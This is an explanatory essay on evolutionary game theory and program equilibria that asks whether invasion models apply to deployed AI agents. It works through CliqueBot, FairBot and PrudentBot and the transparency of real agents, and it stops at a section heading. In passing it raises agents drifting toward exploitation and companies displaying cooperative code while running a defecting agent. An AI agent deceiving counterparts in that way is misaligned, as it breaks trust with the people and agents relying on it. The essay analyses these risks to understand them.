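# Do replicator and invasion models describe ecosystems of deployed AI agents?

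## Programs that read each other's code, and how invasion is modelled

Evolutionary game theory studies how competing behaviours spread or die out in a population when those with higher payoffs become more common. Biologists developed it for animals, and economists and philosophers later applied it to habits and norms. Some researchers now apply it to computer programs that read each other's source code before they play a game, and their models give fairly definite answers about which programs last. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, reason as if such results might carry over to the AI agents that companies write, sell and update. They had language models write programs of this sort and put the average payoffs into an equation from evolutionary game theory. They argued that if deceptive agents get higher payoffs than cooperative ones, deployed agents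 might drift toward exploitation whatever objectives they started with. No user or company chose between agents in that study. All the growth came from the equation, so the argument depends heavily on the equation's assumptions.

### The game

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates it with a trade of caps. Bill has a blue cap and wants a red one, while Rose has a red cap and wants a blue one. Both would rather have two caps than one. Each must decide whether to hand over their cap. Each does better by keeping it, whatever the other does, but both prefer swapping caps to both keeping their own.

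Ending up with both caps scores 5, a swap scores 3, keeping one's own cap scores 1, and giving a cap away for nothing scores 0.

| Payoff to the player choosing the row | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices where neither player gains by changing alone. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call these the traditional payoffs. Other authors use different numbers but rank the outcomes the same way. The numbers can affect how fast one program displaces another, but they don't affect what the programs below do, because none of them uses the payoffs.

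In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has each player submit a program instead of choosing a move directly, and a computer runs both programs. He was thinking of software agents that act for users on the internet. In one example, two programmers must each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Because a program is both a list of instructions and a file (an observation Tennenholtz credits to John von Neumann), each program can read the other before it picks a move. A source-reading program is one that receives its opponent's source code as input and conditions its move on it.

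A program equilibrium is a set of submitted programs from which no player gains by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz's example is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who switches to any other program faces a defector and gets at most 1. So mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the one-shot game, without repetition, reputation or outside enforcement.

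The idea predates its name. According to *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that does the same thing. A program might run forever, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) suggests treating that as defection. A program also needs access to its own text to compare it with another program's. If the rules don't provide that access, the programmer has to write a quine, a program that can reproduce its own source code.

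### Five programs

Five programs are enough for most of the argument. In plain pseudocode:

```
CooperateBot(opponent):
    cooperate

DefectBot(opponent):
    defect

CliqueBot(opponent):
    if the opponent's code is identical to CliqueBot's code:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect

FairBot(opponent):
    if there is a proof that the opponent cooperates with FairBot:
        cooperate
    else:
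        defect

PrudentBot(opponent):
    if there is a proof that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot
    and there is a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

All of them except CooperateBot are unexploitable, in the sense that they never cooperate with an opponent that defects. (For FairBot and PrudentBot this relies on the proof system proving only true things.)

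Barasz and colleagues call Tennenholtz's program CliqueBot. Its weakness is that it checks the other program's text rather than its behaviour. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that one irrelevant change, such as an extra comment in the code, makes two such programs defect against each other.

FairBot avoids this by cooperating only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, but this is not obvious, because it seems that both would fail to find a proof and then defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and all of them got it wrong at first.

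The two FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Under the theorem, if a proof system at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. Let S be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". A proof of S would make FairBot cooperate, which would make S true. This reasoning can be carried out within the proof system, so the system proves the conditional and, by Löb's theorem, S itself. Both FairBots therefore find the proof they are searching for. They cooperate even if their texts differ, for example because they are written in different programming languages. Critch extended the result to programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length, provided the limit is large enough, and Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*,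 have since checked a version of it by computer.

Barasz and colleagues were still dissatisfied with FairBot because it cooperates with CooperateBot, earning 2 points less than it would by defecting. PrudentBot also tests whether its opponent would defect against DefectBot. CooperateBot would not, so PrudentBot defects against it and earns 5 points.

For FairBot, that extra test requires a proof that it defects against DefectBot, which means proving that FairBot's own search finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Ordinary arithmetic cannot prove that any such search fails unless it assumes its own consistency. Barasz and colleagues therefore run the extra test in a stronger system, which adds that consistency as an axiom. A program with a limit on proof length cannot use a stronger system in this way and can only search for longer proofs. Whether a PrudentBot of that kind cooperates with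 itself or with FairBot depends on an unsolved problem about the length of consistency proofs, as Duclaux and colleagues show. The table below assumes the unlimited version of PrudentBot.

| Payoff to the row program | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
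| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Barasz and colleagues call the set-up artificial, mainly because it assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code. They add that the proof searches might take impossibly long, and they do not treat any of this as a forecast.

### From two players to a population

A game can have many program equilibria. Two CliqueBots are in equilibrium, and so are two FairBots, but so are two DefectBots, because no program earns more than 1 against a DefectBot. More generally, Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium exists for any payoffs that the players can reach in the original game and that give each player at least what they could secure against a hostile opponent (here, 1). The theory therefore needs an account of how players arrive at a particular equilibrium, and evolutionary game theory offers one.

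Imagine a very large population of agents, each of which carries one design. A design is whatever passes from one agent to another in copying: a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its system prompt (the standing instructions it runs under), the code around it, or a decision rule inside any of these. For the moment a design is just one of the five programs. Agents meet in random pairs and play once. Write:

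- $x_i$ for the share of the population that carries design $i$, so that the shares add up to 1;
- $a_{ij}$ for the payoff design $i$ earns against design $j$, which is an entry in the table above;
- $f_i = \sum_j a_{ij}x_j$ for the payoff design $i$ can expect against an opponent drawn at random;
- $\bar f = \sum_i x_i f_i$ for the average payoff in the whole population.

The replicator equation is then

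$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f).$$

The left side is the speed at which the share of design $i$ changes over time $t$. A design's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average, so a design with a below-average payoff loses share. The equation doesn't define the unit of time, so anyone applying it to a real system has to specify how much growth a point of payoff produces, and over what period.

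The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) derives the replicator equation from successive generations, in which each type's next share is its current share multiplied by its fitness and divided by the average fitness. The resulting equation has an extra division by the average fitness on the right-hand side, which scales the rate of change by the same factor for every type without affecting the direction of change.

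The same entry reports a 1998 result by the economist Karl Schlag showing that the replicator equation also describes populations that change through imitation rather than reproduction. In his model, each player picks another at random, compares their payoffs from the last round, and, if the other did better, switches to the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. The equation might therefore apply to firms choosing software, though Schlag's result assumes this quite specific imitation rule.

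### DefectBot among CooperateBots

Invasion is the growth of a design that starts at a very small share. The simplest case has two designs. Let a share $x$ of the population run DefectBot and the rest CooperateBot. A CooperateBot earns 3 when it meets another CooperateBot and 0 otherwise, which comes to $3(1-x)$ on average. A DefectBot earns $5(1-x) + x$, or $5-4x$. DefectBot's lead is $2-x$, which is positive at every share, and the replicator equation reduces to

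$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(2-x).$$

If DefectBot starts at 1 per cent of the population, it reaches half after about 2.5 units of time and 99 per cent after about 6.6. Meanwhile the average payoff, $3 - x - x^2$, falls from 3 to 1. In this model, a program's share grows when it earns more than the others, even if this lowers the average. Duclaux and colleagues find the same invasion with somewhat different payoffs.

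A population of only CooperateBots would have stayed that way forever. The equation multiplies existing shares, so a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero, and DefectBot was present only because the modeller added it.

### What it takes to keep newcomers out

To say when a resident design resists invasion in general, the biologist John Maynard Smith defined the evolutionarily stable strategy. Write $a(r,m)$ for what the resident design $r$ earns against a newcomer $m$, and likewise for the other pairings. Then $r$ is evolutionarily stable if two conditions hold for every possible newcomer:

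1. $a(r,r) \ge a(m,r)$: the newcomer does no better against residents than residents do against each other.
2. If those two payoffs are equal, then $a(r,m) > a(m,m)$: the resident does better against the newcomer than newcomers do against each other.

While newcomers are rare, nearly all their meetings are with residents, so those meetings settle the matter unless they produce a tie. In a tie, the occasional meeting between two newcomers decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a bare example: two players of one type earn 2 together, and every other pairing earns 1. A lone newcomer of that type earns 1 like everybody else, so nothing pushes it out, and once it meets another of its kind it starts to spread. (DefectBots visited by FairBots are in exactly this position, with 3 in place of 2.)

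In a strict equilibrium, every alternative design earns strictly less than the resident design, so the equilibrium satisfies the definition without the tie-break. A population of CliqueBots is an example. Residents earn 3 from each other, and any other program earns at most 1 from them, even a copy of CliqueBot that differs only by a comment.

Evolutionary stability guarantees only that a strategy can resist newcomers in small numbers. Under a 1979 theorem by Josef Hofbauer and colleagues, quoted in the encyclopedia entry, a strategy is evolutionarily stable exactly when there is some threshold share below which any newcomer earns less than the residents. For CliqueBot against a rival CliqueBot with one comment changed, the threshold is one half, so a rival that starts at 60 per cent wins. The theorem covers one newcomer at a time, so it doesn't guarantee that a stable strategy can resist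 two that arrive together.

FairBots and CooperateBots earn 3 in every pairing, so under the replicator equation any mixture of the two stays constant. In a real, finite population, the shares would change because some agents happen to leave more copies than others. This random change in the shares of designs that earn the same is called neutral drift.

### Chance in small populations

The replicator equation leaves out chance. The usual model that includes it is the Moran process, from population genetics. The population has a fixed size $N$. At each step one agent produces a copy, with a probability proportional to its payoff, and the copy replaces an agent drawn at random. Eventually a single design holds all $N$ places, which is called fixation. If every design earns the same, a lone newcomer reaches fixation with probability $1/N$, since each of the $N$ agents is equally likely to be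 the one whose descendants take over.

For a newcomer with a different payoff, the probability of fixation is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\prod_{i=1}^{k} c_i/d_i},$$

where $d_i$ is the average payoff of the newcomers when there are $i$ of them, and $c_i$ that of the residents. Put one DefectBot among 99 CooperateBots. No agent plays itself, so $d_i = (499-4i)/99$ and $c_i = 3(99-i)/99$, and $\rho$ comes out at about 0.41. That is forty times the neutral figure of 0.01. It also means that the DefectBot disappears more often than not, usually while it still has only a handful of copies, even though it out-earns every CooperateBot at every moment. The replicator equation, given the same start, has it win every time.

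The result also depends on the selection intensity $w$, which is how strongly payoff in the game affects a design's growth compared with everything else that affects it. Suppose copying depends on $(1-w) + w \times \text{payoff}$. The probability of 0.41 assumes $w = 1$. With $w = 0.01$, it drops to about 0.02, only twice what chance alone would give.

### What the equation assumes

Some researchers dispute that AI systems evolve at all. Even if they do, a forecast from the replicator equation rests on six assumptions about how agents spread. None of these follows from the Prisoner's Dilemma or the logic of the five programs, so each has to be checked against how people and companies write, buy, copy and update agents.

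- There are very many agents. With a hundred of them, as above, a favoured newcomer can easily fail.
- They meet at random. Martin Nowak and Robert May instead put players on a square grid where each plays only its neighbours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows one such grid filling up with defectors when exploiting a cooperator pays 2.8 and mutual cooperation 1.1. With the 2.8 cut to 1.2, cooperators and defectors persist side by side. Under the replicator equation defectors take over in both cases.
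- Growth is proportional to payoff in the game. Price, habit, marketing and contracts do not appear in the equation.
- Copying is faithful, so that a copy plays exactly as its original does. CliqueBot is the extreme case, since a copy with one altered character already belongs to a different clique.
- New designs are rare and blind. The modeller adds one at a tiny share, lets the population settle, and only then adds another, with no designer who studies the residents first and writes something to beat them.
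- There is no delay. Growth at any moment depends on payoffs at that same moment, as if every user learned at once how each design was doing and could act on it immediately.

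## What the models conclude about source-reading programs

Applying the replicator equation and the Moran process to the payoff table for the five programs leads to five conclusions.

1. Rare programs that recognise each other can invade a population of DefectBots.
2. CliqueBot is a strict equilibrium, so no rare newcomer can invade it. Two incompatible cliques shut each other out, and the one with more than half the population wins.
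3. DefectBot cannot invade a population of FairBots.
4. CooperateBots can enter a population of FairBots by neutral drift. Once they make up more than half of it, DefectBot can invade.
5. PrudentBot blocks that drift for as long as it is present, but FairBot can drift into a population of PrudentBots.

The first three follow from the payoffs alone. Conclusions 4 and 5 also involve chance, so they depend on how many agents there are.

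### Recognisers among DefectBots

CliqueBot, FairBot and PrudentBot each earn 3 against their own kind and 1 against DefectBot, so one calculation covers all three. Suppose one of them has a share $e$ of the population and DefectBots have the rest. The newcomers earn $3e + (1-e) = 1+2e$. DefectBots earn 1 whoever they meet. The newcomers are therefore ahead at any share above zero, and the replicator equation becomes

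$$\frac{de}{dt} = 2e^2(1-e).$$

The invasion starts very slowly because of the square: the newcomers gain only from meeting each other, and they seldom meet while they are rare. Starting from 1 per cent, they take about 51 units of time to reach half the population, then only 3 more to reach 99 per cent. DefectBot took 2.5 units to go from 1 per cent to half among CooperateBots. Starting from 0.1 per cent, the newcomers take about 500 units to reach half.

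In a finite population, a lone recogniser can gain a second copy only by chance. Even so, with one recogniser among 99 DefectBots and $w = 1$, the Moran formula gives a fixation probability of about 0.10, ten times the neutral probability.

Duclaux and colleagues ran the replicator equation on eight source-reading programs, including DupocBot, their name for a FairBot that searches only for proofs up to a fixed length. All 1,000 randomly drawn starting populations ended in full cooperation, even though universal defection was also an equilibrium. This is weak evidence for conclusion 1, since a random starting mixture usually contains plenty of DupocBots.

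A variant of the experiment is closer to an invasion from rarity. It adds two programs, one of which cooperates with DefectBot but defects against DupocBot, raising DefectBot's payoff relative to DupocBot's. Once DupocBots were very rare, they had to go through the same slow start, and in 23 of the 1,000 runs the population was still defecting at time $10^9$, when the simulation stopped.

The newcomers' payoffs also depend on whether they recognise one another. FairBots and PrudentBots cooperate with each other, so their shares add up. If the newcomers are instead split into ten incompatible cliques of equal size, each clique earns only $1 + 0.2e$.

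Some source-reading programs simulate their opponent instead of looking for a proof. One of these, the $\epsilon$-grounded FairBot, cooperates outright with a small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies its move. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that the random step stops two simulators from simulating each other forever. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* proves that this program and the proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other, so they too can invade together. But the random step also lets a DefectBot occasionally exploit the simulator. On its own, the simulator gains on DefectBots only when its share of the population is above $\epsilon/(2-3\epsilon)$, about half a per cent when $\epsilon$ is 0.01.

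Evolutionary game theorists had a version of conclusion 1 that doesn't need source code. *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (Robson, 1990) considers games with several evolutionarily stable strategies, some with higher payoffs than others. It introduces a mutant that sends a signal without reducing its payoff and looks for the same signal in its opponents. The mutant plays the higher-payoff strategy against opponents who signal and the population's usual strategy against those who don't, so it loses nothing when its signal isn't returned. Such a mutant, which Robson called a secret handshake, can displace any stable strategy that has a lower payoff than another.

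Defection is the only evolutionarily stable strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, adapted the handshake to this game and made the signal costly. Mutants who cooperate only with fellow signallers still invade the defectors. Then another mutant can send the signal and defect. With the payoffs used here, and before the cost of the signal, it would earn 5 from each handshaker, while handshakers earn 3 from each other. Defection returns until a group with a different signal appears and the cycle starts again. As the probability of mutation goes to zero, cooperation occurs half the time on average. In simulations with more frequent mutation, cooperation sometimes lasted for long periods.

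A source-reading program avoids the problem of fakers because it checks the strategy itself. Anything with CliqueBot's exact text will behave like CliqueBot, and no sound proof system can prove that a defector will cooperate.

### Competing cliques

Let clique A have a share $a$ of the population and let clique B, whose text differs by one comment, have the rest. Members of A earn $3a + (1-a) = 1+2a$, and members of B earn $3-2a$. The replicator equation gives

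$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(1-a)(2a-1),$$

which is positive above one half and negative below it. A clique that starts with 51 per cent reaches 99 per cent in about 5.5 units of time. At an even split the average payoff is 2, a point less than either clique would earn with the population to itself.

When there are more than two cliques, a clique with share $x_i$ of the population earns $1+2x_i$, so the largest always grows. Barasz and colleagues compared a population of CliqueBots to an "all-out war between incompatible cliques". Under the replicator equation, the largest clique takes over the population, whatever else is good or bad about its code. FairBots and PrudentBots also earn 3 among themselves and 1 against CliqueBots, so neither can replace CliqueBots unless it starts with more than half the population. A population of CliqueBots therefore cannot gradually switch to a better program.

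Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017) found in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* that selection can produce this kind of recognition without anyone designing it. They studied the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where players see each other's past moves but not each other's code. They used an evolutionary algorithm to train three finite state machines, simple programs that move between a fixed number of internal states. Each candidate began as half of a small population and faced one of 150 opposing strategies in a Moran process. It was scored on its average probability of fixation, meaning that it took over the whole population.

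Two of the three machines developed handshakes. One opens with two cooperations and a defection, and cooperates afterwards if its opponent has done the same. The other opens with a cooperation and a defection. The third has no handshake, and it was the only one trained with random errors in the moves (1 per cent). Three machines are too few to tell whether the errors prevented one from developing, but Knight and colleagues warn that noise might make handshakes brittle.

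They then ran Moran processes between all pairs of 164 strategies, in populations of 2 to 14. The table gives some results for populations of 14. At that size, a lone newcomer with no advantage or disadvantage would take over the population 7.1 per cent of the time.

| Machine | How often a lone newcomer replaces it, on average | Rank as an invader, out of 164 |
|---|---|---|
| Handshake of two cooperations and a defection | 0.3% | 46 |
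| Handshake starting with a cooperation and a defection | 0.5% | 30 |
| No handshake | 4.1% | 16 |

The best invaders were strategies trained to maximise their total payoff. They were generally cooperative and didn't defect first, and the best of them took over the population 21 per cent of the time.

This fits conclusion 2. Recognising only its own kind helps an established population keep others out, but makes it harder for a newcomer to invade. The analogy is inexact because a handshake requires at least one defection against a partner that might have cooperated, whereas the five programs read code without losing any payoff. The training also favoured recognition, because a machine that starts with half the population meets its own kind from the outset, which a real newcomer would not.

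### FairBots and what drifts into them

Conclusion 3 is the counterpart of conclusion 1. When DefectBots make up a share $d$ of a population of FairBots, FairBots earn $3-2d$ and DefectBots earn 1, so $d$ falls whenever both programs are present. Even from half the population, it falls to 1 per cent in about 2.8 units of time.

The argument also applies to newcomers other than DefectBot. FairBot is unexploitable, so no newcomer can get 5 from it. A newcomer that cooperates with FairBot and gets cooperation in return earns 3, the same as FairBots earn from each other. Any other newcomer earns at most 1. FairBot is therefore neutrally stable, which means some rare newcomers can tie with it but none can beat it.

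CooperateBot is one of the programs that tie, so its share changes only by neutral drift. Suppose it has drifted up to a share $c$ and a single DefectBot arrives. The DefectBot earns 5 from CooperateBots and 1 from FairBots, or $5c + (1-c) = 1+4c$ on average. The residents earn almost exactly 3, so the DefectBot does better when $c > 1/2$.

The threshold is the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, divided by the gain from exploiting a cooperator over mutual defection. Here that is $(3-1)/(5-1)$, or one half. Duclaux and colleagues use payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, which give a threshold of two thirds. That is also the largest share of CooperateBots in any fully cooperative equilibrium they found. CooperateBots survived in 962 of their 1,000 runs on the original eight programs, alongside DupocBots and usually a third program. Their model is deterministic, so it could not show whether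 CooperateBots would later drift past the threshold.

What happens after DefectBots get in depends on how many FairBots are left. Let $c$, $f$ and $d$ be the shares of CooperateBots, FairBots and DefectBots:

- FairBots earn $d$ more than CooperateBots, because they don't let DefectBots exploit them.
- DefectBots earn $2(c-f)$ more than FairBots, so they are ahead only while CooperateBots outnumber FairBots.

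The invasion therefore depletes the CooperateBots that made it possible. We can calculate where it ends because, if $r = c/f$, the quantity $r - \ln r$ has the same value before a tiny number of DefectBots arrives and after they have died out. If CooperateBots start at 60 per cent, DefectBots peak at about 9 per cent and then disappear, leaving 38 per cent CooperateBots. If CooperateBots start at 90 per cent, DefectBots peak at 89 per cent and the average payoff falls below 1.05 before the FairBots recover. If drift has already removed every FairBot, DefectBots take over completely, and cooperation can return only through an invasion of the kind in conclusion 1.

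Matthijs van Veelen's *Robustness against indirect invasions* (2012) calls this pattern an indirect invasion, in which a mutant with no advantage spreads by chance and allows a second mutant, which does have an advantage, to invade. *In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) shows that in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that is likely enough to continue after each round, every equilibrium has some neutral mutant that can start an indirect invasion. *In and out of equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2012) describes simulations in which populations spend most of their time in equilibrium but regularly move from one equilibrium to another through indirect invasions.

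Conclusion 4 may matter less in practice than it seems to, for two reasons. The first is that the descendants of a single CooperateBot are less likely to reach half the population when the population is large. The chance is about 1 in 50 in a population of 100, and about 1 in 500,000 in a population of a million.

The other is that drift is neutral only when there are no DefectBots. If new arrivals keep DefectBots at a steady 1 per cent of the population, the ratio of CooperateBots to FairBots halves about every 70 units of time. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) reports a similar effect in repeated games, where mutation makes cooperative equilibria more robust against neutral invasions.

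### PrudentBot as a barrier

When PrudentBots, with share $p$, join a mixture of FairBots and CooperateBots, FairBots still earn 3. PrudentBots earn $3+2c$ because they exploit the CooperateBots, which earn only $3-3p$. If there are any PrudentBots at all, CooperateBots earn less than both other programs, so their share falls. With 5 per cent PrudentBots, a small share of CooperateBots halves about every 5 units of time.

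PrudentBots also become more common as CooperateBots die out. If CooperateBots have drifted to 30 per cent while PrudentBots are at 1 per cent, PrudentBots will reach about 23 per cent by the time the CooperateBots are gone.

Barasz and colleagues preferred PrudentBot to FairBot for a different reason. They thought it was a mistake to feel obliged to cooperate with something merely because it cooperates unconditionally. Their deliberately silly example is a cold virus, which "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, but nobody would infect their friends to repay it. This argument concerns how a single player should act, but in a population, PrudentBot also protects the other cooperators by exploiting CooperateBots.

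The protection lasts only while PrudentBots remain. FairBots and PrudentBots earn 3 whichever of the two they meet, so once the CooperateBots have gone, only chance changes their proportions. A single FairBot among 99 PrudentBots has a one per cent chance of eventually replacing them all, after which CooperateBots can drift in as before.

PrudentBot's test also has a gap. Suppose a program defects against DefectBot's exact text and cooperates with everything else. PrudentBot cooperates with it, because PrudentBot can prove that the program cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot. The program therefore earns 3 against PrudentBots and against copies of itself, so it can spread among PrudentBots by drift. A DefectBot with an added comment no longer matches the exact text, so it earns 5 from the program and can invade once the program makes up more than half the population. Conclusion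 5 therefore holds for the five programs in the table, but not for every possible program. Barasz and colleagues list one open problem as the study of an agent that would cooperate only after proving that its opponent is unexploitable. Such an agent would defect against this program.

If reading code lowers a program's payoff by $k$ points per game, recognisers gain on DefectBots only when they make up more than $k/2$ of the population, and CooperateBots outscore the FairBots that were keeping DefectBots out. PrudentBot also loses ground to FairBot if its extra test lowers its payoff further. These results weaken conclusions 1, 3 and 5. Van Veelen and García prove something similar for repeated games, where unconditional defection is the only evolutionarily stable strategy if complexity carries any payoff penalty.

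### Strict stability or flexibility

Of the five programs, only CliqueBot is both cooperative and strictly stable, but its cooperation fails when a copy differs by even a comment. FairBot and PrudentBot tolerate changes in the code but are only neutrally stable. This tradeoff does not depend on which five programs were chosen.

Barasz and colleagues define a class of programs, including FairBot and PrudentBot, whose moves depend only on what they can prove about their opponents' behaviour. They prove that every program in the class treats two opponents alike if those opponents provably behave alike. If a program in the class cooperates with itself, a copy with an added comment earns 3 against the original and 3 against itself. The copy ties with the original on both of Maynard Smith's conditions, so the original is not evolutionarily stable. CliqueBot avoids the tie only by defecting against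 a program that behaves exactly as it does. Barasz and colleagues use this defection to prove that CliqueBot is outside the class.

FairBot's tie with a reworded FairBot is harmless, since populations of the two behave identically. But FairBot also ties with CooperateBot, which behaves quite differently towards DefectBots. The gap in PrudentBot's test has the same cause. A program that tests others on only a few particular cases will tend to let in a newcomer that behaves well in those cases and differently in others.

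Barasz and colleagues consider a compromise in which a CliqueBot also accepts other programs on a list it carries. If the listed programs are all reworded versions of the same program, and all the versions accept one another, drift among them does no damage and other programs are still kept out. Barasz and colleagues find this inelegant because the programmer has to work out in advance which programs to trust. Also, if a developer rewrites the program after finalizing the list, existing copies will defect against the new version.

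## Checking whether the agents can read each other's code

All five conclusions assume that each program receives the other's complete source code before it moves. Deployed agents seldom have that much access to each other's code.

Duclaux and colleagues proved a general result about agents that see less of each other's code. Suppose each player can swap their program for one that makes a different move, without changing anything the opponent sees. Then the only outcomes of program equilibria (leaving aside equilibria in which players randomise) are the Nash equilibria of the original game, which for the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. If Bill's program cooperates with Rose's, Rose can replace hers with a defecting program that looks the same to Bill's. Bill's program still cooperates, and Rose gets 5 instead of 3. So cooperation depends on whether the visible part of an agent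 would look different if the agent were going to defect.

They also simulated cases in between, with the same eight programs and payoffs. Each program received a signal that narrowed down which of the eight it was facing, and it cooperated if it was confident enough that the opponent was one it would cooperate with. The results had a sharp threshold. When programs required 80 per cent confidence, every equilibrium was mutual defection if the signal removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty, but every simulated population reached full cooperation if it removed 48 per cent. When they required 50 per cent confidence, the threshold was only 7 or 14 per cent, depending on the type of signal. These numbers probably don't carry over to real agents, which have no list of eight possible opponents to start from.

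### What deployed agents reveal

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents from public information up to the end of 2025. Twenty-three are fully closed. The other seven, including OpenAI Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, have a published framework, which is the code that passes instructions to a model and carries out the actions it returns. But the model makes most of the decisions, and nearly all 30 agents rely on models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, which are mostly closed. Someone who reads the framework to learn whether the agent will cooperate will usually find a call to a model on another company's server. Nine of the business platforms also let the customer choose the model, so the same framework can behave in different ways.

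The system prompt is usually hidden as well. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude chat apps, but a company that builds its own agent on Claude writes its own prompt and doesn't have to show it to anyone. Sometimes no single company has the agent's whole design. Businesses that use HubSpot's Breeze platform fill in the fields of a prompt template, and HubSpot runs the result on OpenAI models. Staufer and colleagues point out that the business can't inspect the model and the platform can't anticipate every use, so neither could disclose the agent's complete strategy.

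Agents do exchange interface descriptions. Twenty of the 30 support the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools, in which a server lists its tools and the inputs they take. Six support Agent-to-Agent, a standard for passing tasks between agents, in which an agent publishes a card with its name, address and skills. Neither the list nor the card includes the rule an agent uses to decide whether to keep its side of a bargain. A company could put a defecting model behind the same card, which is the swap in the theorem above. If two agents see only each other's interface descriptions, the theorem predicts that both will defect in a one-shot game.

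Six of the 30 agents identify themselves to websites with strings like those of an ordinary Chrome browser, so a website can't tell from the string that they are agents. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests cryptographically, which lets a website check that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not what the user told it to do. A crude CliqueBot could use such signatures to cooperate only with agents from the same company, but it would cooperate even with one whose user had told it to defect.

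More disclosure of the usual kind wouldn't help much. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found in an earlier survey, *The AI Agent Index*, that developers generally gave ample information about what their agents can do. An opponent can learn from this that an agent is able to keep a promise, but not whether it will.

### Why published weights are not a readable strategy

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A CliqueBot could compare two weight files, but the same weights behave differently under different prompts, so it would also have to compare the prompts and the surrounding code.

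FairBot would have a harder time, because it needs to know what the weights will do. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, give two reasons why one neural network can't simply take another's weights as input. First, a network may have billions of weights, and a network large enough to take them all in would be larger still, so its opponent would have to grow in turn. Second, many different lists of weights produce the same behaviour. For example, reordering the units in a hidden layer along with their connections changes the list but not what the network computes. There is no known way to tell from such a list whether the network will cooperate with FairBot.

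If an agent's weights are published, someone who also has its prompt and surrounding code can simulate it by running it, much as the $\epsilon$-grounded FairBot simulates its opponent. But a language model's output is usually partly random, so a single run shows only one of the things the agent might do.

### Showing that the displayed code is the code running

In Tennenholtz's set-up, one computer receives and runs both programs, so the code each program reads is the code that runs. Two companies that run agents on their own servers have no such computer. Either company could display FairBot's code while running DefectBot, and the displayed code would then be no better evidence of how its agent will act than an interface description.

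A third party that both companies trust could run the two agents. Another option is remote attestation. Some processors can compute a hash (a short fingerprint) of the software loaded into a protected area and sign it with a key built into the chip. The other company compares this with the hash of the code it was shown. It has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the hash has to cover everything that affects the move, including the weights and the prompt. If the attested program uses an outside model to choose its move, the other company can learn almost nothing about its strategy from the hash. Cryptographic methods can also prove that a particular output came from a particular program, without special hardware, but for large neural networks this still takes a great deal of computation. With any of these methods, the program's move also has to be final, because if a user can cancel the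 deal afterwards, the other company can't tell from the code what will happen.

Smart contracts avoid most of these problems. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain such as Ethereum, where many computers run the same code and agree on the result. The compiled code is public, and a running contract can look up the hash of another contract's code. CliqueBot is therefore easy to write as a smart contract, because it only has to compare its opponent's hash with its own and cooperate if they match.

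Even here there are complications:

- Two contracts with identical code can hold different stored data. If the decision depends on the data, matching hashes aren't enough.
- Many contracts forward their work to a second contract that the owner can replace, so the behaviour can change after others have read the code.
- Every step of a computation costs a fee, and the network limits how many steps fit in one transaction. That rules out long proof searches, and so FairBot in its original form.
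- A language-model agent that owns a cryptocurrency wallet doesn't thereby become readable. Its payments are public, but the model that decides on them runs somewhere else.

Smart contracts can also remove the dilemma. If Bill and Rose were trading digital tokens instead of caps, each could deposit theirs in a contract that swaps the tokens once it has both deposits and otherwise returns them. Neither would need to know anything about the other's strategy. So although smart contracts are the clearest real case of readable code, the people using them often don't need programs that read each other's source.

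### How well language models read strategies

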